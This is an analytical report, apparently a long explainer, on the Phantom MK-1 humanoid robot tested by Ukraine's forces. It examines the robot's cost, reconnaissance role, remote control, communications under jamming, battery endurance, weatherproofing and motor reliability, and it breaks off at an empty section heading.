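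Militarnyi puts the price of a Phantom at about $150,000, as much as 13 of the ground robots Ukraine already buys. By the middle of 2026, Ukraine's forces had received 1,028 of those robots through one official online marketplace for 487 million hryvnias ($11.7 million), or about $11,400 each, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots*. The difference matters because so many machines are lost. Russia lost roughly 500 in August, and replacing that many would cost $5.7 million at the ground robots' average price and $75 million at the Phantom's.

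Pathak said in the TIME story that the price of a Phantom would probably fall below $20,000 once Foundation reached half a million robots. If he meant the total number built, that would take more than 12 years at 40,000 a year, the rate Hiru News says Foundation wants to reach by the end of 2027. Even then, $20,000 would be well above what Ukraine now pays for an average ground robot.

### Legs or wheels

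The best argument for legs is that they could help a robot move through buildings. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that the stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors of modern urban combat "were created for human movement". Humanoids could have advantages there over tracked and four-legged robots, according to The Next Web. Many tracked robots can climb some stairs, but few could climb a ladder, and a four-legged robot needs an added arm to open a door or pick up a box.

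LeBlanc argues that a humanoid can use equipment made for human bodies, and told TIME that "having a humanoid really unlocks the entire U.S. military". That argument has little to do with supplies, though it may be a good reason to give a robot hands. Anything that can grip the handle of a water container can carry it, and an army that wanted its ground robots to unload themselves could start with a tipping platform or a simple arm.

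Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says in The Next Web's report that making robots look like humans is "a complex and expensive engineering challenge", whereas the war in Ukraine has shown the need to adapt rapidly and manufacture cheaply. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks robots that fly, work underwater or run on tracks will take over from soldiers before humanoids do.

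Ukraine's purchases so far are consistent with Sisson's view. Its Defence Ministry approved 67 new models of ground robot in the first half of 2026, and none of them walks on two legs, Euromaidan Press reports. The robots that succeed there run on wheels, tracks or four legs. A wheeled robot has the practical advantage of staying upright when its battery runs out.

Bondar and Sisson have different parts of the job in mind, so their views are compatible. Wheels are clearly better for the kilometres up to a position, but legs could be better for the stairs down to a cellar where soldiers are sheltering. A ground robot might bring the load to the stairwell for a humanoid to carry down. The army would then have to buy and maintain both machines to replace a soldier who is already inside a building when he picks up the load. The case for the Phantom as a supply carrier therefore depends on how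 many positions have a dangerous gap that a humanoid can cross and a wheeled robot can't. Foundation has not published an estimate of that number.

### Ukraine's own humanoids

News of a grant competition for Ukrainian-made humanoids, run by Ukraine's Brave1, came out on 2 July 2026, according to Gwara Media's *Ukraine to hold grant competition for developing humanoid robots for Ukrainian military*. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania lanza un programa para desarrollar robots humanoides* (2026) lists carrying ammunition and supplies, evacuating the wounded and scouting among the robots' intended tasks. A robot with the MK-1's payload could carry small loads of ammunition and supplies but could not lift a casualty.

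Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, cited the rapid development of humanoids in China and the United States as the reason. In *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots to help Armed Forces*, a Censor.NET report, he said the first robots would be simpler and later ones more complex. Euromaidan Press attributes this gradual approach to the limitations of the Phantom MK-1. That is plausible, but Hrytseniuk doesn't mention the Phantom in the remarks these outlets quote, and Brave1 had already developed drones and ground robots in the same way.

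Little grant money is available for humanoids. Humanoid Guide's *Ukraine funds combat humanoid robots through Brave1 grant* notes that the first reports named no recipients, amounts or delivery dates. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects* later listed humanoids among several priorities sharing more than 100 million hryvnias, including laser air defence, radars and ways to stop glide bombs. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new grant list reads like map of war* (2026) converts the whole amount to $2.4 million, which would buy 16 Phantoms at $150,000 each.

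Brave1's regular grants go up to 8 million hryvnias per project, or about $190,000 at the same exchange rate. If a similar ceiling applies to humanoids, a Ukrainian team would have to develop one for little more than the price of a single MK-1. A grant of that size is enough for a prototype that can walk and lift something, and it doesn't commit the army to anything.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister when the competition was announced, had left office by 26 September, when he launched a more ambitious project, the "Army of Robots", at a technology conference in Lviv. YAC News describes it as a network of private defence firms linked to a company that Fedorov is founding with backing from Alex Karp, chief executive of the American data-analysis firm Palantir. The firms are to test their machines with Ukrainian military units.

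Fedorov wants a humanoid to strike its first Russian soldier within six months, by late March 2027. He also wants robots and drones working under shared algorithms to take a Russian position without infantry within a year. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukrainian forces had already captured a position with only drones and ground robots in April, so the shared algorithms would be new, and perhaps the humanoids. Six months is very little time for a humanoid. Foundation bought much of its technology ready-made and still took nearly two years to bring a robot to Ukraine, and that robot couldn't get up after a fall.

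Fedorov wants humanoids to start by reloading machine guns, replacing batteries and installing sensors. Carrying supplies comes later, as work for ground robots and humanoids together. This order makes sense because Ukraine's ground robots already complete a thousand missions a day and can haul boxes without hands, but can't change a battery. The supply pickup that Foundation chose for its demonstration therefore seems like one of the less useful things a humanoid could do in Ukraine, though probably one of the easier ones to show.

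## Reconnaissance and remote control

Scouting was the first job reported for the Phantoms in Ukraine, and it is harder than fetching boxes because the robot must enter a place, observe what is there and get that information to people in time for them to use it. If it films two soldiers in a farmhouse but breaks down before sending the footage, it has achieved nothing. A floor plan may stay useful for weeks, but a soldier's position can be out of date within seconds.

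Aerial surveillance by a drone can show who goes in and out of a house, but rarely what is inside. Scouting doesn't require target selection, which is the decision about which of the observed people or objects to attack, but Foundation's plans bring the two close together. A news video on Dailymotion describes the Phantom as designed to identify targets autonomously while people control any use of force. Once software has labeled a figure in a doorway as an enemy soldier, much of the target selection is already done.

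### Bunkers and cellars

In the TIME story that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted, LeBlanc argues that humanoids could scout "in places that drones can't access, like low bunkers". In *Terminator?*, a podcast interview from late 2025, Koetsier asked Pathak why the military needs humanoids. Pathak answered that soldiers are often "the first body into a situation" they know nothing about, and that an army unwilling to risk them inside a building can only bring the entire building down from the air.

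The bunker claim is only partly true. The same TIME story reports that small drones already fly through windows, and an entrance that fits a soldier in body armour is wide enough for a small quadcopter. A closed door or a net across the opening would keep a drone out. Low ceilings are more awkward for the Phantom than for a drone, because the robot is 1.75 m tall and would have to walk with bent knees.

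A dark cellar at the bottom of a staircase, with the door shut, is hard for both a drone and the Phantom. A drone crew would need something else to open the door. The Phantom has hands, which should give it an advantage here, but Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps, a firm that advises on humanoids, told the BBC that today's commercial models can barely handle warehouse packing, "let alone open a door", according to Hiru News.

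The robot then has to find each step with its feet. It has no lidar, which would supply its own light, so its cameras need a lamp that anyone in the cellar might see. The robot weighs 80 kg, so it is unlikely to surprise them even without the lamp. After the stairs, it has to enter a room it has never been in. Robert Griffin of IHMC gave the BBC a similar example, saying a robot would struggle to leap in through a window of unknown height, keep its footing on rough ground and then find its way around unfamiliar rooms.

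If the door is open, a small drone looks like the better scout. It flies over stairs and rubble, reaches the cellar in seconds and is cheap to replace, although it is noisy and can't fly for long. A four-legged robot can stay longer, and its lower height suits a bunker. Fankhauser says such robots cross terrain more quickly and efficiently than humanoids, and Semafor reported in April that the US military was testing them for reconnaissance.

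That leaves the Phantom to scout places where someone must open a door, climb a ladder or move an object to see anything. Towns have many such places, but the robot has to survive the approach. A Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions Russian drones and rough terrain stop Ukraine's ground robots from reaching their destination four times out of five, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

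Pathak doubts that an unarmed scout would work. He told Koetsier that if the first body in is "docile", the enemy will not expose himself, so it has to be "first body in and deadly". By that reasoning, the MK-1s in Ukraine, which probably carried no weapons, were poorly suited to the job. A robot that can't look behind a wardrobe may report that a room is empty when someone is hiding in it. Still, a frightened soldier might shoot at an unarmed robot too, and its operators would then learn his position, though they might lose the machine.

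### Looking like a soldier

The TIME story also claims that, as a scout, the Phantom may mislead enemy surveillance because its heat signature resembles a person's. A thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that surfaces give off. A person at rest produces about 100 watts of heat, spread over the whole body. The MK-1's heat comes from its computers and motors, so it would probably appear as a warm chest and warm joints on a cooler shell.

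Pathak told Koetsier that the robot's gearboxes were over 95% efficient and gave off very little heat. This helps them last longer but makes the robot less like a warm body. The TIME story includes no measurement to support the resemblance. However, a soldier seen from a drone high overhead appears as only a few bright pixels, and an upright shape moving at walking pace might well be mistaken for a soldier.

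If the enemy fires on anything shaped like a soldier, the Phantom's disguise works, but the robot gets hit. It is poor value as a decoy because a small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, while a Phantom costs military customers about $100,000 even at the lower of the published prices, the one Politis reports. A heated dummy on a cheap ground robot could draw the same fire. Looking like a soldier is even less useful for scouting, since a scout needs to see before anyone notices it. A shot does reveal where the enemy is, provided the robot is transmitting video at that moment.

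The resemblance could also fool Ukrainian sentries. If they saw a warm, upright figure walk out of a Russian-held building at night, they would have seconds to decide whether it was theirs.

### What the robots scouted in Ukraine

In July, Pathak mentioned mapping interiors. InternetUA later mentioned reconnaissance, and the Dailymotion video describes the robots as "reportedly used in reconnaissance missions", without details. No account describes a building that a Phantom mapped, a picture it sent back or a unit that acted on one.

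In April, Pathak described only supply pickup to Business Insider, whose article presents reconnaissance as something humanoids could do in the near term. Semafor wrote the same month that Foundation "is training robots to survey enemy territory", so the robots were apparently still learning to do this. The Public's *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line*, which draws on CNBC's report, calls logistics the main focus of the tests, which does not rule out some limited scouting.

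All of this is consistent with a robot having filmed the rooms of an empty house some time in the spring. That would have been a sensible first test of mapping, but much easier than mapping a house with an enemy in it.

### Headset and Cortex

In *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, Orrall describes steering a Phantom by headset at Foundation's headquarters for CNET in 2025. CNET's video shows the robot punching, walking, falling over and dancing "the robot".

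Copying the operator's movements works well for the robot's arms but poorly for its legs, because an operator in a dugout has no room to walk the robot's route and can't feel it losing its balance. The robot's centre of mass is about a metre above the ground, and at that height a small lean nearly triples every third of a second if nothing corrects it. The robot's own computers therefore have to keep it balanced, even when a person is steering.

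With Cortex, a person sets a goal, such as mapping the inside of a building. Foundation has trained the robot for such goals with demonstrations in videos, images and text. Hiru News describes two AI models that work together. A reasoning model turns the goal into a plan, which for a cellar might be to open the door, go down the stairs, look around each room and come back. A world model predicts how the surroundings will respond, for instance that the door will swing towards the robot or that a loose board will tip. It learns from internet videos and from the robot's own handling of objects, which is why the BBC's reporter found the robot handling children's blocks.

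Turning a plan into movements is the difficult part. In *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, Pathak told Asplund that Foundation could adapt an existing language model to write the plan, but that nothing "off the shelf" was good at working out how a hand should move to pick up an apple.

Pathak told Koetsier the robot was "autonomous on how, but not on what", meaning that it works out how to move while a person decides where it goes and whether it shoots. He also told Asplund that a remote operator should step in whenever the model makes a mistake. He said robots without autonomy provide "no value" and rejected control by operators alone, since a robot working three shifts would need three of them, or 30,000 for a fleet of 10,000.

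People still steer most ground robots in Ukraine from a distance, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), and they are valuable because the operator survives if the robot is destroyed. An operator can step in less reliably for a scout robot than for a factory robot, because the robot's AI model is most likely to go wrong in an unfamiliar cellar, where the radio is also most likely to fail.

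None of the accounts reports which method controlled the Phantoms in Ukraine. If a person in a headset steered the robot on every delivery, the demonstration tested its body but showed almost nothing about Cortex. A short, rehearsed route would have suited either method.

### Keeping contact

A supply robot that loses contact can in principle still finish its route and deliver the box, but a scout can't pass on what it has seen unless it gets back.

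Video uses most of the link's bandwidth. Starlink satellite terminals on Ukraine's ground robots sometimes get only 10 megabits per second, according to *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*. A compressed high-definition stream needs very roughly 5, so at that speed an operator could watch two of the MK-1's eight cameras in high definition, or all eight at much lower quality. Vadym Burukin, who runs the drone start-up Huless, says driving fast requires at least 30 frames per second, and that at 10 there is a huge chance of ending up "in a minefield or in a tree".

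The Phantom's slowness makes a low video frame rate less of a problem. At 10 frames per second, the robot moves 17 cm between frames at top speed, while a vehicle doing 36 km/h moves a metre. But even smooth video can mislead an operator about depth, which would be a hazard on cellar stairs. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes cases in which a bomb-disposal team leader had to approach and disarm a device by hand, and concludes that a robot's sensors can give its operator too little sense of depth.

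Walls are a more basic obstacle, because concrete and earth absorb radio waves and a satellite terminal needs a clear view of the sky. A Phantom with a terminal on its back would probably lose contact on the stairs, before it had filmed anything useful.

A jammer can also disrupt the link by transmitting noise on its frequencies, so that the receiver can't pick out the signal. A jammer close to the robot may drown out the operator's commands while the robot's pictures still get through, so he can see the robot walking but can't stop it.

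South China Morning Post's *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones* (2026) reports that Russia had deployed powerful jammers against Starlink by July 2026. Mukhina (2026) reports in *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers* that Russia has since fielded more and camouflaged them. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist, suggests that each covers about 25 square kilometres. Covering 100 km of front to a depth of 5 km would therefore take at least 20, which is not many for an army of Russia's size. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, Beskrestnov calls communication "the most important and most difficult issue" for ground robots.

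Ukrainian crews get around these problems by combining links. The Lowy Institute reports that they back up Starlink with ordinary radio and airborne relays, which pass on the signal from above hills and buildings. One unit also uses Wi-Fi bridges, fibre-optic lines and mesh networks, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. In a mesh, every radio passes on the others' messages, so traffic can go around one that fails. Khomenko's *Ukraine Unveils New Battlefield Internet That Keeps Ground Robots Online* describes a mesh for ground robots that uses nodes on the ground instead of in the air. This mesh is called Phantom 3.0, but it shares the robot's name only by coincidence.

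The MK-1 could probably use any of these. The smallest Starlink terminals weigh little more than a kilogram, though they would drain the battery faster. The robot's hands might be an advantage, because it could place one small relay at the cellar door and another on the stairs. None of the reports on the Phantom mentions such an arrangement.

Fibre-optic cable looks even better for a cellar, since it carries plenty of video and jammers and walls don't affect it. It limits the robot's range, though, and RAND notes that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. Brave1 tried seven fibre-controlled ground robots in spring 2025. They withstood jamming, but their cables caught on debris and vegetation, according to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025).

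A walking robot might also catch its ankle in a loop of cable, especially on the return trip. It could cut the cable before turning around and walk back under Cortex's control, since it would already have sent its pictures.

Satellite links are also vulnerable to political decisions. On 14 October 2026 Ukraine's military command reported that drones with Starlink terminals were losing their connections above 160 km/h. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026), the limit fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and then rose again. The article cites reports that the Trump administration was behind the restrictions. A robot walking at 6 km/h would have stayed connected, but a complete shutdown would have disconnected it.

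Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* reports that, after the loss, Russian troops had to steer their ground robots from close by with handheld consoles, which brought them into the open. A Phantom's operator would be even more exposed, because someone wearing a virtual-reality headset can't see a drone coming. The alternative is to let Cortex finish the job alone and collect the recording when the robot returns. The recording would still provide a floor plan, but it would arrive too late to show where an armed man is.

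A scout that gets stuck in an enemy-held building is also likely to be captured. The TIME story compares captured drones to flying smartphones because they store or transmit so much intelligence. A Phantom might hold video of its whole route from the shelter it left, details of its radio link and a copy of Cortex. Encryption and automatic wiping would limit the damage, but the accounts of the Ukrainian tests mention neither.

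## Battery life

A robot can also get stuck because its battery runs out. Foundation has not disclosed the size of the MK-1's battery or how long the robot works on a charge.

CNBC's report in May 2026 criticized the MK-1's battery life, but outlets that retold the report differ on why. Militarnyi writes that the battery life is too short for "large-scale deployment", which could mean that keeping hundreds of robots charged is impractical even if a crew can manage one. The Next Web writes that it is too short for "sustained deployment", which would be a problem even for a single robot. Pathak had told Business Insider in April that robot soldiers need longer battery life, but he gave no figure for the MK-1.

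The only published figure is an estimate of two to three hours per charge, given in one version of the Humanoid.Guide catalogue entry with no explanation of how it was reached. Another version, at Humanoid.guide, lists the runtime as "Not specified".

### Energy, power and distance

A battery's capacity, in watt-hours (Wh), is the energy it stores. The robot's power draw, in watts, is how fast it uses that energy. Endurance is how long the robot works on one charge, and range is how far it can walk in that time:

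endurance = capacity ÷ average power

range = endurance × speed

A humanoid uses power even when it stands still, so walking slowly saves less energy than one might expect. Its computers, cameras and radio stay on. Joints like the MK-1's don't lock, so the motors have to hold up the body, and an electric motor converts current into heat when it holds a load, even if it isn't turning. The motors also constantly make small corrections to keep the robot balanced.

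The electronics alone can account for about half of a legged robot's typical power use, as they do in Spot, a four-legged robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics. According to the company's *Spot Specifications*, Spot's 564 Wh battery typically lasts about 90 minutes, which implies an average of 376 watts. With the motors off and everything else on, it lasts 180 minutes, which implies 188 watts.

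Engineers compare walking machines of different sizes by their cost of transport, the energy needed to move one newton of weight by one metre:

cost of transport = power ÷ (weight in newtons × speed)

If the MK-1 draws 450 watts when it walks at its top speed of 1.7 metres per second, a 1 kWh battery would last 2.2 hours and take it 13.6 km. The robot weighs 80 kg, or about 785 newtons, so its cost of transport would be 450 ÷ (785 × 1.7), or about 0.34.

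If the MK-1 drew 250 watts standing and its power consumption rose steadily with speed, it would draw 350 watts at half speed. It would then run for 2.9 hours, longer than at full speed, but cover only 8.7 km.

A cost of transport of 0.34 is respectable. A person of the same weight walking at the same speed also burns about 450 watts of food energy. The person's advantage is that body fat stores about 9 kWh per kilogram, compared with about 0.2 kWh for a battery pack.

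The 450 watts and the 1 kWh are assumptions, but figures for other humanoids suggest that they are reasonable. The American company Figure says in *F.03 Battery Development* that the 2.3 kWh battery of its third robot lasts five hours "at peak performance", which implies an average of 460 watts. Humanoid Hub's *Unitree H1*, a specification page for a Chinese humanoid, lists a 0.864 kWh battery and a runtime of 1.5 to 2 hours, which implies between 430 and 580 watts. These averages come from advertised runtimes, which may include a lot of standing still, rather than from measurements of a walking robot.

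The H1 also weighs only about 47 kg. If the MK-1 used as much power per kilogram, it would draw between 740 and 980 watts and drain the assumed 1 kWh battery in 1 to 1.4 hours. That is probably too pessimistic, because a heavier robot doesn't need proportionally more computers and cameras. At 450 watts, running for the catalogue's two to three hours would require 0.9 to 1.35 kWh, which is consistent with the assumed battery size.

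### A load and a cold day

A 20 kg box makes the robot a quarter heavier. If the energy it uses per kilogram per metre stays the same, its power draw also rises by a quarter, to about 563 watts.

Cold reduces the energy the robot can get from its battery. In a lithium-ion cell, ions move through a liquid between two electrodes, and they move more slowly when the liquid is cold. This raises the cell's internal resistance, so its voltage drops further whenever the motors draw current, and the battery reaches the robot's cut-off voltage while it still holds charge. Most of that charge becomes available again when the battery warms up.

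Temperatures in Kyiv are often a few degrees below freezing in February. A battery left standing in such weather could plausibly lose 20% of its capacity, depending on the type of cell and how cold it gets.

| Conditions | Usable capacity | Average power | Endurance | Range at 1.7 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild weather, no load | 1,000 Wh | 450 W | 2.2 h | 13.6 km |
| Mild weather, 20 kg load | 1,000 Wh | 563 W | 1.8 h | 10.9 km |
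| Cold, no load | 800 Wh | 450 W | 1.8 h | 10.9 km |
| Cold, 20 kg load | 800 Wh | 563 W | 1.4 h | 8.7 km |

The cold-weather figures may slightly overstate the loss for a robot that keeps moving, because the computers next to the batteries in the MK-1's torso give off heat. The loss would be greatest just after a long wait outdoors with the power off.

The figures for carrying a load are more likely to be too generous. Atlas, Boston Dynamics' factory humanoid, weighs 90 kg and can carry 30 kg for sustained periods. The company's sales sheet, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), gives Atlas's battery life as four hours, or two with heavy lifting. If power use rose only in proportion to total weight, a 30 kg load would reduce four hours to three. A drop to two hours means that heavy lifting doubles the average power use.

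Raising the load takes only a minor share of the extra energy. Lifting 30 kg by one metre every ten seconds requires about 30 watts of mechanical power. Much of the rest probably turns into heat in the motors, which grows with the square of the torque, so a joint that has to hold twice the torque wastes four times as much power. Carrying a box in front of the chest strains a robot's shoulders, elbows and back in this way for the whole trip. If a load doubled the MK-1's consumption too, the robot would last only 53 minutes in the cold.

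### From hours to a mission

Even 53 minutes would be enough for one supply pickup. In the earlier example, with a drop point 50 m from the shelter, the robot needed just over 12 minutes for all its trips. At 563 watts, that uses about 115 Wh, or a seventh of the battery's capacity in the cold. Battery life is therefore a poor reason to doubt that the robot can do the task Foundation demonstrated in February, provided that it starts fully charged and somebody switches it off afterwards.

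Keeping the robot ready is hard because deliveries at the front don't follow a timetable. A robot that waits at the entrance drawing 250 watts empties a 1 kWh battery in four hours without carrying anything.

On a longer errand, the robot's range is much shorter than an advertised range would suggest. If the robot walks to a building, waits there for an hour and returns with 20 kg of equipment, it has 800 Wh to use in the cold, of which its operators want to keep a fifth, 160 Wh, in reserve. Waiting uses 250 Wh, which leaves 390 Wh for walking. At top speed, the robot uses about 74 Wh per kilometre on the way out and 92 Wh per kilometre on the way back, so the building can be at most about 2.4 km away.

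So a robot with a range of 13.6 km on paper can work up to 2.4 km from its shelter. Every additional ten minutes of waiting shortens that distance by about 250 m. Broken ground that halved the robot's speed without reducing its power draw would also halve the distance, to 1.2 km.

A wheeled robot uses much less energy than a humanoid while waiting, because it doesn't need its motors to stay upright. It can park near a position with little more than its radio running and still have almost all its energy for the journey home. This partly explains the endurance advantage Parakilas sees in wheeled machines.

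The one-fifth reserve allows for detours, mistakes and errors in the battery gauge, which is less reliable in the cold. The gauge estimates the remaining energy partly from the voltage. A cold battery may read a third full while the robot stands still, then fall below the cut-off voltage when the robot climbs a step. A fifth is a modest margin, given how hard the robot is to retrieve.

### When the robot stops in the open

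An MK-1 would collapse when its battery ran out, possibly onto its load, because its joints turn easily once the motors lose power. To prevent this, its software would have to make it kneel or sit down first. Its radio would also stop working, so its operators might know only roughly where it was.

The earlier calculation for a fall assumed a distance of 50 m, but an empty battery is more likely to stop the robot far from the shelter. The robot was meant to keep soldiers inside, yet recovering it from 1 km away would put two of them in the open for 40 minutes. Jogging to it at 2.5 metres per second would take almost seven minutes, and dragging it back at half a metre per second would take another 33.

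Carrying a spare battery out to the MK-1 works only if the robot has stopped in a posture from which it can stand up. A single soldier would be outside for about 16 minutes, assuming the battery change took three minutes. But the MK-1 can't get up after a fall, so if it had fallen, he would also have to lift the 80 kg robot onto its feet.

The army could send a ground robot to collect the MK-1, but somebody would still have to load it, so many units would probably abandon it.

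### A larger battery

The most obvious remedy is a larger battery. At 0.2 kWh per kilogram, a second kilowatt-hour of capacity would add 5 kg. The heavier robot would draw about 478 watts when walking without a load and last 4.2 hours instead of 2.2, only about a quarter of an hour less than if the extra capacity added no weight.

A larger battery could reduce the payload. If the legs can't carry more than 100 kg in all, adding 5 kg of battery reduces the load from 20 kg to 15 kg, and the robot has to make a third more trips to deliver the same supplies. The added battery doesn't help on short pickups, because the robot wouldn't use the extra energy.

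Space also limits the battery. Figure reports that its first robot's battery was so bulky that it fitted only in an external backpack. The company moved the battery into the torso after increasing its energy density by 94% over three generations. The new battery's 2.3 kWh would keep an MK-1 walking for about 4.7 hours, even with the additional weight. Foundation designed the Phantom MKII to run for a similar time, four to six hours, according to the Korean report *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'* (이, 2026).

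A larger battery also burns longer if shrapnel pierces it. Lithium-ion fires are hot, give off poisonous smoke and are hard to put out. They are much more dangerous in a dugout with one exit and boxes of ammunition than in a factory.

### Swapping and charging

In a factory, swapping batteries almost solves the problem. Atlas walks to a charging station and changes its own battery in three minutes. Boston Dynamics says a battery charges in an hour and a half, and Atlas runs for two hours even with heavy lifting, so two batteries can keep one robot working almost continuously. If an MK-1 had only one battery and had to stop for an hour and a half to charge it, the robot would be available about 60% of the time in mild weather and about half the time in the cold with a load.

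Atlas's battery station needs mains electricity and clear floor space. In a dugout, soldiers could change the battery by hand if the robot's design allows it. The Unitree H1 has a quick-swap battery, according to Humanoid Hub, but the published descriptions of the MK-1 don't mention one. If the MK-1's batteries are sealed in its torso, the whole robot has to stay next to the charger while they charge.

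A vehicle could bring charged spare batteries from the rear. For occasional pickups the added weight would be small, since the 115 Wh in the example corresponds to just over half a kilogram of battery. An MK-1 that walked around the clock would use almost 11 kWh a day, or 54 kg of batteries, and would have to make nearly three trips a day just to carry them.

A small petrol generator produces 1 kWh from roughly half a litre of fuel, which weighs less than 400 grams, compared with 5 kg for a charged battery that holds the same energy. But a generator is noisy, its exhaust is hot enough to show up on a thermal camera, and running it inside a closed shelter would poison the people there.

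Charging time depends on the power supply. At 400 watts, the output of Spot's power supply, a 1 kWh battery needs at least two and a half hours. At the 2 kilowatts that Figure advertises for fast charging, it would need a little over half an hour, but few dugouts can spare that much power, because soldiers also need electricity for radios, drone batteries and satellite terminals. Pathak recalled the power going out during his visit.

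Charging a lithium-ion battery below freezing can deposit metallic lithium inside it, which permanently reduces its capacity and can cause a short circuit. A robot that has been out in freezing weather may therefore have to warm up before charging.

Heat also slows charging. Boston Dynamics says its Spot robot reaches 80% on its dock in about 50 minutes in 25 °C air, but needs about two and a half hours at 35 °C. A crowded, badly ventilated dugout could get that warm in summer.

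### Resting

The easiest remedy is for the robot to use less energy while waiting. If it sits or lies down, its motors can switch off because they no longer have to hold it up. This probably isn't enough, because Spot's electronics would still empty Spot's battery in three hours with the motors off. To wait a whole day, the robot would also have to shut down its main computers and cameras, leaving on only a small receiver to wake it. A 5-watt receiver would use 120 Wh in 24 hours.

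A robot in sleep mode can't see its surroundings and needs time to start up when a delivery arrives. Outdoors, its battery would also cool down just before the legs need the most current. The MK-1 also has difficulty getting back on its feet. Inside a shelter, it could sit on a bench or hang in a frame, and a soldier could help it up. At an observation point 2 km away, nobody would be there to help, so it would have to stay standing and keep using power.

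## Water, dust, falls and hands

The MK-1 is neither waterproof nor dustproof, according to Humanoid Guide's summary of the BBC report. This is a problem for a robot that waits outdoors for hours, because water can short-circuit a circuit board or corrode a connector, and grit wears down the load-bearing surfaces in a gearbox.

### What a seal has to keep out

Engineers rate a casing with the IP ("ingress protection") code, defined in the international standard IEC 60529. The first digit covers solids and the second covers water. An X replaces a digit if the manufacturer claims no rating for it.

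| Digit | As first digit: keeps out | As second digit: withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | objects of 50 mm or more | drips falling vertically |
| 2 | objects of 12.5 mm or more | drips when tilted by 15° |
| 3 | objects of 2.5 mm or more | spray up to 60° from vertical |
| 4 | objects of 1 mm or more | splashes from any direction |
| 5 | enough dust to prevent harm | water jets |
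| 6 | all dust | powerful water jets |
| 7 | – | immersion to 1 m for 30 minutes |
| 8 | – | harsher immersion, on terms the manufacturer agrees |
| 9 | – | hot, high-pressure jets at close range |

Outdoor equipment often carries an IP67 rating. The 6 means that no dust gets into the casing during up to eight hours in a chamber of swirling talcum powder, usually while a pump sucks air out of the casing. The 7 means that the casing can spend half an hour under water without letting in enough to do harm. If the casing is at least 85 cm tall, the tester lowers it until its top is 15 cm below the surface, so a standing MK-1 would have its feet under 1.9 m of water.

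Neither test involves mud packed into a moving knee, or seals that have rubbed against grit for a month. IP67 doesn't cover pressure washing either, because a casing that survives still water can leak under a jet. That matters because the quickest way to clean a muddy robot is with a hose.

The immersion test also uses water at nearly the same temperature as the casing. If a robot with 50 °C air sealed in an unvented torso fell into a ditch of 5 °C water, the air would cool and its pressure would drop by about 14%. The drop would add as much inward pressure on the seals as 1.4 m of water, which is more than the test depth for a small casing.

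Humanoid.guide lists the MK-1's ingress protection as "Not specified". IP54 would probably be enough for carrying boxes through rain. A robot that might fall into a flooded shell hole needs a rating ending in 7, which covers temporary immersion, so the rating it needs depends partly on how well it balances.

In February the ground in much of Ukraine repeatedly freezes and thaws. The top few centimetres melt while the soil below stays frozen, so the water can't drain and the surface turns to mud, which often lasts into April. The black soil is sticky, and a 3 cm layer on a sole measuring 25 by 10 cm adds about 1.3 kg that the leg has to swing forward at every step. By early summer the same soil can dry to a fine dust. If the two Phantoms stayed from February to June, as the BBC's report suggests, they were in Ukraine for both the muddy and the dusty periods.

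The MK-1 is hard to seal because each rotating joint needs a rubber ring pressed against a moving shaft. Friction from the ring makes the joint harder to turn, and Foundation's main selling point is a joint that turns with less than 1 newton-metre of torque. A closed casing also traps heat from the computers and motors. A fitted waterproof suit, like the covers on some factory robots, would be a cheap stopgap, but it would trap heat too.

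Foundation had planned waterproofing by late February, so it did not need wartime testing to find that the robot lacked it. RBC-Ukraine's *Robots in real war* (2026) says the trials exposed serious technical limitations, but it relies on Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots for Battlefield* (2026), which retells CNBC's report.

### When one motor fails

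In April Pathak told Business Insider that robot soldiers must withstand shock as well as water and dust. The TIME story puts the number of motors at about 20, and Militarnyi adds that each one must function reliably. If each motor has a probability *p* of lasting a mission, and failures are independent of each other, then

probability that all 20 last = *p*²⁰

If a robot needs all 20 of its motors, and each has an independent 99% chance of lasting a mission, the robot has about an 82% chance of finishing without a motor failure. With motors that are 99.9% reliable, the chance rises to about 98%. To reach 99%, each motor could fail only about once in 2,000 missions. A tracked vehicle with two drive motors reaches 98% with motors that are only 99% reliable.

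If the MK-1 has one motor for each of its 29 degrees of freedom, the figures fall to 75% and 97%. But a robot can still walk back with a failed neck motor. For ten leg motors alone, the figure in the 99% case is 90%.

Motor failures are independent if one failure makes no other more or less likely. In a real robot, a puddle or a hard fall can disable several motors at once. If each motor is still 99% reliable, these shared failures improve the odds of a trouble-free mission, because the failures are concentrated in fewer missions. The probability that all 20 motors last ranges from 80%, if no two ever fail on the same mission, to 99%, if they always fail together, so the 82% for independent failures is close to the worst case. Puddles and falls are a problem because they make each motor less reliable.

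A 99% chance of each motor lasting a two-hour mission looks low if the motors are as durable as Pathak suggests. He told Asplund that modern electric motors "usually don't break", and told Koetsier that Foundation's factory robots worked three shifts a day and that he wanted robots to last six to eight years. Six years of continuous work is about 52,600 hours. A motor that failed on average once in 50,000 hours would have a 99.996% chance of lasting the mission, and the chance of all 20 lasting would be 99.9%. To bring each motor down to 99%, conditions in Ukraine would have to cut its average life by a factor of about 250, to 200 hours.

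If the motors are anywhere near as durable as Pathak hoped, ordinary wear is unlikely to make an MK-1 fail on a supply run. He was describing a design goal, and no Phantom was old enough to have met it. Grit, water and the impacts from the robot's frequent falls are more plausible causes.

### Staying upright

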